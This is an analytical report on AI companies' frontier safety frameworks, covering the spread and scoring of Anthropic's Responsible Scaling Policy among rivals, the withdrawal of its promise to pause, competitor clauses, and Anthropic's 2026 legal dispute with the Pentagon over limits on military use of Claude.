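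A designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, had to make sure all this happened and report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also promised to write the scheme into its contracts with the companies that distribute its models, so that they would take the same or similar precautions. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would judge a model's danger as if other companies' language models did not exist, because otherwise every developer could excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to somebody else's.

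Anthropic (2023) assured customers that its scheme changed no product then on sale. It hoped other laboratories would adopt the scheme, creating a "race to the top".

Anthropic credited ARC Evals, the non-profit testing group now called METR, with originating the idea of responsible scaling policies. It said it had also written its own policy in the spirit of government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States.

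### Who followed, and when

Nearly every framework appeared close to an international summit on AI.

| Date | Who published | Nearest government event |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Six weeks before the Bletchley summit in Britain |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Less than seven weeks after Bletchley |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Days before the Seoul summit |
| Later in 2024 | Naver, Magic | After Seoul |
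| Early 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere, xAI (a draft), Nvidia | Around the Paris summit of February 2025 |

The most important event was the Seoul summit, where the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu AI. The commitments, summarised in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), aim for companies to manage severe risks effectively, be accountable for how they do it, and be open about it. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, developers without a framework had to publish one before the next summit, in France. Four more companies (01.AI, Magic,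 MiniMax and Nvidia) signed later, bringing the total to 20.

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. Almost all of that growth came in the first weeks of the year. Five companies had a framework before the deadline, and seven published one around it. METR listed 12 policies in the March edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and the same number in December.

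This pattern counts against the commercial version of Anthropic's claim. If rivals had been copying Anthropic to win customers or recruits, the number of followers should have risen gradually as Anthropic grew. But Anthropic made its big gains among American businesses in late 2025 and 2026, after that number had stopped growing. In early 2026, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, still counted eleven followers. A public promise with a deadline works differently from commercial competition, because any journalist can check who has missed it.

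OpenAI is the strongest case for imitation of Anthropic. It published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, before anyone had set a deadline, and the two companies were competing for the same researchers. But OpenAI has described the framework as something it published following the Bletchley summit. The British government was advocating what it called responsible capability scaling that autumn, and Anthropic replied in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, welcoming the idea and saying it wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. OpenAI therefore had both a rival's example and a government's request in front of it, and the dates don't show which one prompted the framework, though they do rule out Anthropic's market share as the cause.

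Anthropic's RSP clearly had some influence. Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, write that many companies modelled their frameworks on it, and that lawmakers later drew on the frameworks too. Most plausibly, METR and Anthropic supplied the design while governments supplied the pressure. Anthropic may have helped to persuade the governments by showing that a company could publish such a framework and keep selling its products. Britain and South Korea might have asked for much the same without the RSP, since METR was already promoting the idea, but probably later or in vaguer terms.

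The deadline worked much better on American companies. Nine of the 11 American signatories published a framework. Only three of the nine signatories from other countries did: Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada.

### How much they copied

METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements, most of which Anthropic's 2023 policy already contained in some form.

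| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on a released model | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A timetable for tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

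Six policies have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Cohere's policy has four. The company rejected part of the scheme, arguing that studies of self-replicating AI and of radiological and nuclear risks were still too immature to build a policy on. Its framework focuses on risks closer to its business customers, such as malware and discriminatory decisions.

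Even the definitions look alike. OpenAI now defines severe harm as the death of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, almost exactly Anthropic's 2023 wording. There is also evidence of imitation in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The RSP had called for this, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind were under no obligation to Anthropic to do it. But all three companies were at the frontier and faced the same danger at about the same time.

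METR's count records whether an element is present, not how thorough it is. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, published a more detailed study in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the same twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the people who decide. Each criterion could earn from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and a firm "we will" earned more than "we may consider". One or two researchers gave the first marks, and two more checked them for consistency.

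| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Finding risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
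| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best practice among peers | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The marks are low partly because of the standard used, since nuclear power has had decades to develop its rules. The last row is more useful because it compares the companies only with each other. To get it, Stelling and colleagues took the best mark any company had earned on each criterion and combined them. Suppose one company scored 90% and 10% on two criteria, and another scored 10% and 50%. Their averages would be 50% and 30%, but a company that copied the better commitment on each criterion would average 70%.

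A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. At least one competitor has already made each of these commitments, so they are hard to dismiss as impossible. If a race to the top is working, the median should climb towards 54%. It may still do so, since most of the frameworks were less than a year old, but the evidence so far suggests that companies are copying the outline and leaving out the strongest parts.

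The named officer is a good example. The measure is inexpensive, and Anthropic had such an officer from the start, but more than two years later Stelling and colleagues found no other company with a clear equivalent. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero, including OpenAI, though its internal Safety Advisory Group earned it 90% on a separate criterion for advisory committees. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group. An officer with real authority limits executives' freedom, which the simple rule of benefits and sales doesn't take into account. None of the twelve, including Anthropic, promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

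Companies don't always keep their written commitments, either. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put specific capability thresholds in its draft safety framework of February 2025. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The final version of the framework, published in August, omitted them. xAI had also promised to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

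Stelling and colleagues scored the documents, not the companies' conduct, so a careful company that writes little would score badly. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which may have contributed to G42's third place. Still, market position explains little of the ranking below the top two, since G42 finished ahead of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all vastly larger. Anthropic and OpenAI were one point apart, although OpenAI had far more customers at the time.

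### The pledges to the White House

Governments had begun collecting safety promises before Anthropic published the RSP. In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have testers attack their models before release, share information on risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and help people recognise AI-made images and sound. They also promised to report what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and use AI on big problems such as climate change. Anthropic acknowledged that its ASL-2 measures overlapped substantially with these commitments, so a good part of the first RSP restated what seven companies had already promised the American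 government.

Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well the companies had kept their commitments. The team broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording, and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three quarters and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

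| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. (Adobe's figure looks like a slip, because the study's own averages work out only if Adobe scored 50%.)

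The companies did best on marking AI-made content, with an average score of 92%. That average is inflated because half the companies don't make models that produce images or sound and so passed automatically. The eight that do still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a shared technical standard, so they could meet the commitment with a method they had agreed on together.

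The 16 companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme against theft by insiders, a measure the RSP had also required. Some of the zeros are unfair, because a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security and several signatories barely develop models. But the gap between security and other areas still fits the idea that companies copy what customers can see. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising, while only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave government testers access to their models.

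OpenAI, which led the market at the end of 2024, also had the highest score, but it beat Anthropic by only one indicator out of 30. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. General commercial size mattered much less, as Apple came last and Nvidia reached only the median.

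The members' lead has several possible causes. The Forum publishes guidance that helps members meet such promises. The White House wrote the commitments with large model developers in mind, and those companies publish more documents for researchers to find. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which practices the companies would have adopted anyway, because the White House set up no system for tracking them. Smaller signatories had 15 months to copy the leaders before the scoring, and on average they met fewer than half the indicators.

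### The state of the frameworks in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's July index, which covers evidence up to early June, graded nine companies' safety frameworks separately from their overall conduct. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. All five have published frameworks, and several expanded theirs that spring. The institute links these expansions to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU.

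Its reviewers complained of faults similar to those SaferAI had found. Companies rarely put numbers on their thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would force a company to act. The reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind had the authority to stop a release. xAI named no decision-maker, so they called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also objected that the leading companies had softened their promises to pause, and one blamed Anthropic's retreat for weakening frameworks everywhere.

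Williams and Freund had worried about this in March. If companies copied Anthropic's commitments, they might also copy its retreat, without the new risk reports that Anthropic had added to make up for it. But they liked the new version's promise that if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better than its own, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided that the cost is comparable. This makes the race to the top a rule for Anthropic itself, though the cost condition leaves out expensive safeguards, for which companies most need such a rule.

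Anthropic has also kept revising its policy quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since 2023, five of them from this year. OpenAI's framework still dated from April 2025 when the institute graded it. To keep up with Anthropic's text, a rival would have had to rewrite its own every month or two this spring.

The remaining four companies in the index, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral, had published no framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, though both signed the Chinese pledges of December 2024. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, did sign at Seoul, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, contributed a statement to the UK government's press release. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed it among six signatories that had published nothing, along with 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation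 Institute. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before the summit. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

The institute attributes the Chinese companies' marks mostly to Chinese regulation, and slightly to the dedicated safety teams at Z.ai and Alibaba. It gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F for their frameworks. Mistral's F is odd because the company is based in the EU, which regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires developers of the most capable models to give the regulator a framework, so it may have one that the public can't read.

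## The promise to pause, and its withdrawal

Anthropic's most demanding commitment in 2023 was to pause training, delay new releases or do both whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to protect them. It told the British government that this was perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, partly because competitors might carry on while it waited. Amodei's theory is that a leader raises its rivals' standards, but in this case the leader cited what its rivals might do as a reason for promising less.

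### The promise and its exception

The 2023 policy set out what Anthropic would do if a model in training set off one of the warning tests. If the safeguards for the next safety level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. If they weren't, it would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write a better test, update the policy and resume. Otherwise, it would resume only after defining the next safety level and putting that level's security in place. If the model had already passed the danger threshold, staff would lock down its weights at once, and executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

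The one exception was an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic could loosen its own restrictions substantially. Anthropic gave the example of a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would hardly have qualified.

In October 2024, the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* widened the exception in a footnote. The new wording let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. A year earlier, it had refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. The main text still promised a pause, and the change appeared only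 in the footnote.

Anthropic could also change the standard it had to meet. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The new version no longer required Anthropic to protect model weights from theft by employees with access to the systems that handle them. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a few dishonest employees would hardly affect. That argument is reasonable, but the change shows how much freedom a company has when it sets its own standard.

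### Competitor clauses at other companies

A competitor clause lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. The idea dates from the first frameworks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) quotes METR's 2023 introduction to such policies, which Karnofsky had helped to develop. METR suggested that a developer might keep going if other companies' work posed unacceptable risks and the developer had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to admit to its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

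Google DeepMind and OpenAI both adopted a version of the clause in early 2025.

| Policy | When the company may relax | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless "bad actor" is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI could help to stop it | Consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangers the world | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act |
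| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | No condition stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has built or released a model of high or critical capability without comparable safeguards | Judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share evidence of this |

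OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the later three. It applies only after a rival has acted, while Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply when a rival was still on course to act. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but they need not be much stronger. If, to use invented figures, OpenAI blocked 90% of dangerous requests and the rival blocked 20%, OpenAI could in principle drop to 30% if it judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

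Meta built a similar allowance into its definitions. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. If a rival's model already made the attack possible, Meta's model would arguably not uniquely enable it. xAI had less need for such a clause because its final framework dropped the specific thresholds in its draft.

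Anthropic's main rivals, Google and OpenAI, had made their restraint conditional well before Anthropic withdrew its promise. They may have copied Anthropic's footnote, or all three companies may have followed METR's advice. Either way, the exception spread at least as easily as the safeguards.

### What version 3 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It covers four dangers: AI that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, AI that helps expert teams make new ones, AI that could sabotage the organisations relying on it, and AI that can automate research.

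For known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections. These include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, payments to people who find ways round the filters, and security against theft. For models that could automate research, the gap between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends for all developers is much wider. It recommends that every developer be able to show that even users backed by powerful states couldn't use its models, or steal their weights, to cause a catastrophe. The security needed would roughly match level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic itself promises experimental security projects, thorough logging of its AI development, and tests of its models' behaviour. The 2025 version of its policy had required security against state-level thieves before Anthropic could go ahead with such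 a model.

Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy that it considers ambitious but achievable. It publicly grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of the goals by launching experimental security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data-retention rules could improve its safeguards.

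The other new document is the Risk Report, due every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus any internal models that pose significant additional risks, and explains whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the dangers. Anthropic may defend a risky decision by arguing that rivals' models create much of the danger anyway, but it must then compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Outside review is required only for "highly capable" models, and only when Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the report's conclusions.

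The remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing and apply only to these highly capable models, which in version 3.0 meant AI able to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
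| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |
| The evidence about competitors is unclear | No promise to delay |

The last two rows are not in Anthropic's table, but they follow from the conditions in the first two. If Anthropic has one close rival and that rival is careful, Anthropic must match its care, and wait if necessary. If a careless company then catches up, the obligation lapses even though the careful rival hasn't changed. If every developer adopted the same clause, one careless company would free them all from the obligation.

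Anthropic separately promises to make a significant effort to adopt a rival's better safeguard at comparable cost, whatever the rest of the industry does. But it doesn't promise to delay anything while it catches up.

Anthropic has since changed the definition on which the delays depend. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. A model would not qualify if AI tools were merely keeping progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The policy now also says Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises do not cover.

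### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky led the work on version 3 and had been pushing for the change for about a year. He is a senior employee of Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has an interest in its success. His account is still useful because it is franker than the company's and differs from it in places.

Anthropic's official explanation is a collective action problem. It writes that if a careful developer stops while others go on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

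Karnofsky gives more weight to design flaws. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down, at great cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. But two weeks before the change, the company had said that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its research thresholds, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. The old policy was a bad one for a company that assesses its own models, because an honest finding could have been ruinous.

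Karnofsky also thinks the higher security targets were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or putting so much into security that the effect would be similar. He thinks targets help when they are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's earlier push to make its models resist "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around their safeguards, had worked because staff across the company knew what they had to do.

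Karnofsky doubts that a pause would even have alerted governments, because of what he calls the "grey zone". In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, after extensive research, including a controlled trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a developer that pauses at that point will look alarmist and help competitors raise money and recruit.

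Karnofsky's view of those competitors differs from the official one. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so the race is not a collective action problem in the usual sense, where everybody would prefer joint restraint but nobody dares to go first. If he is right, assurances between companies wouldn't be enough, and it would take a law to hold back the reluctant ones.

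### The critics and GovAI

Some critics said that Anthropic had broken its word. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replies that he never meant the policies to produce a voluntary pause, and that Anthropic could always revise them, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed itself. Others had never believed in the commitment. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* had written earlier that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic probably would not pause in practice.

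Williams and Freund, the GovAI researchers, were at first rather negative about version 3 but came to view it more positively. They point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and will add to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have brought far more public scrutiny than publishing a report that admits the danger and justifies going ahead.

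They nevertheless agree that the collective action problem is real. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to play down how much risk its own models added. They prefer its decision to drop the promise and explain why.

They argue that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on the roadmap's goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. They add that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it had by then. A spending floor would cost little compared with a pause, and it would still be useful if rivals were careless.

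### What rivals did next

Karnofsky hoped that other companies would publish their own risk reports and roadmaps, and that outsiders would then compare them. Williams and Freund feared that companies would copy only the withdrawal of the promise to pause.

The evidence for either outcome is thin. In March 2026 Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way. Several companies expanded their frameworks that spring, but legal deadlines were approaching. Williams and Freund also note that California's law and the EU's code of practice already call for much of what Anthropic puts in its risk reports. If a rival publishes something similar, the law will usually be a better explanation than Anthropic's example.

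The Future of Life Institute reviewer who blamed Anthropic's retreat for softer frameworks can't have meant OpenAI, whose April 2025 framework, including its competitor clause, had not changed. Rivals with such clauses had less to withdraw than Anthropic did. Karnofsky went further, saying he did not expect any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, whatever it had written.

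### Can a follower set the leader's limit?

Anthropic's reasoning implies that followers who refuse to match a safeguard determine how far the leader can go on safety. Whether they do depends on how long the safeguard takes. If rivals keep up their pace, a leader that is G months ahead and pauses for D months will be about G minus D months ahead when it resumes. A leader with a four-month lead could pause for three months and still be one month ahead, but a two-year pause would leave it 20 months behind.

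The figures are invented, but they fit Anthropic's choices. It kept the biological safeguards, although they had commercial costs and some rivals advertised looser ones, but dropped the promise to wait for security against states, which could have taken years. It could still delay briefly, since the policy allows it to pause when no promise requires it.

Sales matter little in this calculation. They help a company pay for a pause, but only its technical lead determines how long it can wait before a rival overtakes it. When Anthropic withdrew the promise, it led by several months in capability, according to Amodei, while OpenAI still had far more business customers. Having more customers would not have helped Anthropic build security against state attackers any faster.

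The episode is weaker evidence that followers forced Anthropic to withdraw the promise. No careless rival had overtaken it during a pause, and it never invoked its exception. It acted on a forecast, and Karnofsky says the design flaws mattered more to him. Yet the two reasons are hard to separate, because the old thresholds were so burdensome largely because rivals would have kept going. He concedes that slowing down might have been a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to slow down too.

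Karnofsky does see one advantage in being ahead, which is that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He writes that a company that has already stopped gives its rivals less reason to accept one. On that view, a lead is more useful for negotiating a common limit than for setting an example of restraint.

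## Limits on military use

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Amodei was at the Pentagon defending two limits on the American military's use of Claude. This time the pressure came from a customer, and Anthropic did not give way. Google and OpenAI had already dropped the broader limits they once set.

### Two earlier bans

Thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, so Google let the contract lapse and, in 2018, published a list of things it would not build. Its *AI Principles* ruled out technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump's inauguration, as AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*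 (2025) reported. The company instead promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Two executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, justified the change by saying that the technology had changed rapidly since 2018. Google's *Responsible AI* also cited a global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should win it.

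Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the rewritten policy still barred users from developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fit its mission, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objected that the new policy put legality ahead of safety, since much of warfare is lawful.

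OpenAI had the most popular chatbot when it dropped its ban on military use, so it wasn't struggling to catch up with rivals that had looser rules. It wanted work that the ban ruled out. It's unclear whether the ban had much effect, because OpenAI had earlier declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic never objected to military work in general. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems until February 2026, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Anthropic therefore dominated this small market, while OpenAI still had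 far more business customers overall.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Anthropic already let the military use Claude for offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025 the department told it to remove the remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

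Amodei gave his reasons on 26 February in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. "Lawful" use would therefore include much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. He objected to weapons that choose and attack targets without a human because he considered current models too unreliable. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that he said Anthropic was not categorically against such weapons and that Congress should set the limits in the long run.

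The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons and only wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Its real objection was to a supplier having a say in that use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later told the court that Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could phone for permission if they needed an exception to a limit. A military would understandably dislike that, but the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself, and Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

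### The sanctions and the courts

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

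Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which would have barred a defence contractor from using Claude for its payroll. The formal designation followed on 3 March, yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

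The department had relied on two laws, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

| Date (2026) | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Suspends the sanctions for the time being |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the designation under the other law |
| 27 August | California | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
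| 25 September | Washington | Rules for the department, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Washington | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The California court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a chance to respond. It also held that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic. Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it, and the government had largely abandoned its claim that the company could. The court accepted that the department could choose whichever supplier it liked.

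The majority of the Washington court wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude, before delivery, not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That fear would apply to nearly any developer that trains a model to refuse things, so the ruling matters even to companies that have never dealt with the Pentagon. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

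In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing by the full court likely and notes three major cases since 2018 in which that court reversed rulings in the executive's favour. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

### What the rivals signed

By mid-February, competitors OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). xAI then accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems, and a defence official confirmed the deal on 23 February, the day before Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February, the day of the ban, and Google followed two months later.

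OpenAI published part of its contract, and *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Anthropic also has the first two. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", with conditions. One is that OpenAI's system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's because it forbids only what another rule already forbids. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it, but in the published text only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is cited with a date.

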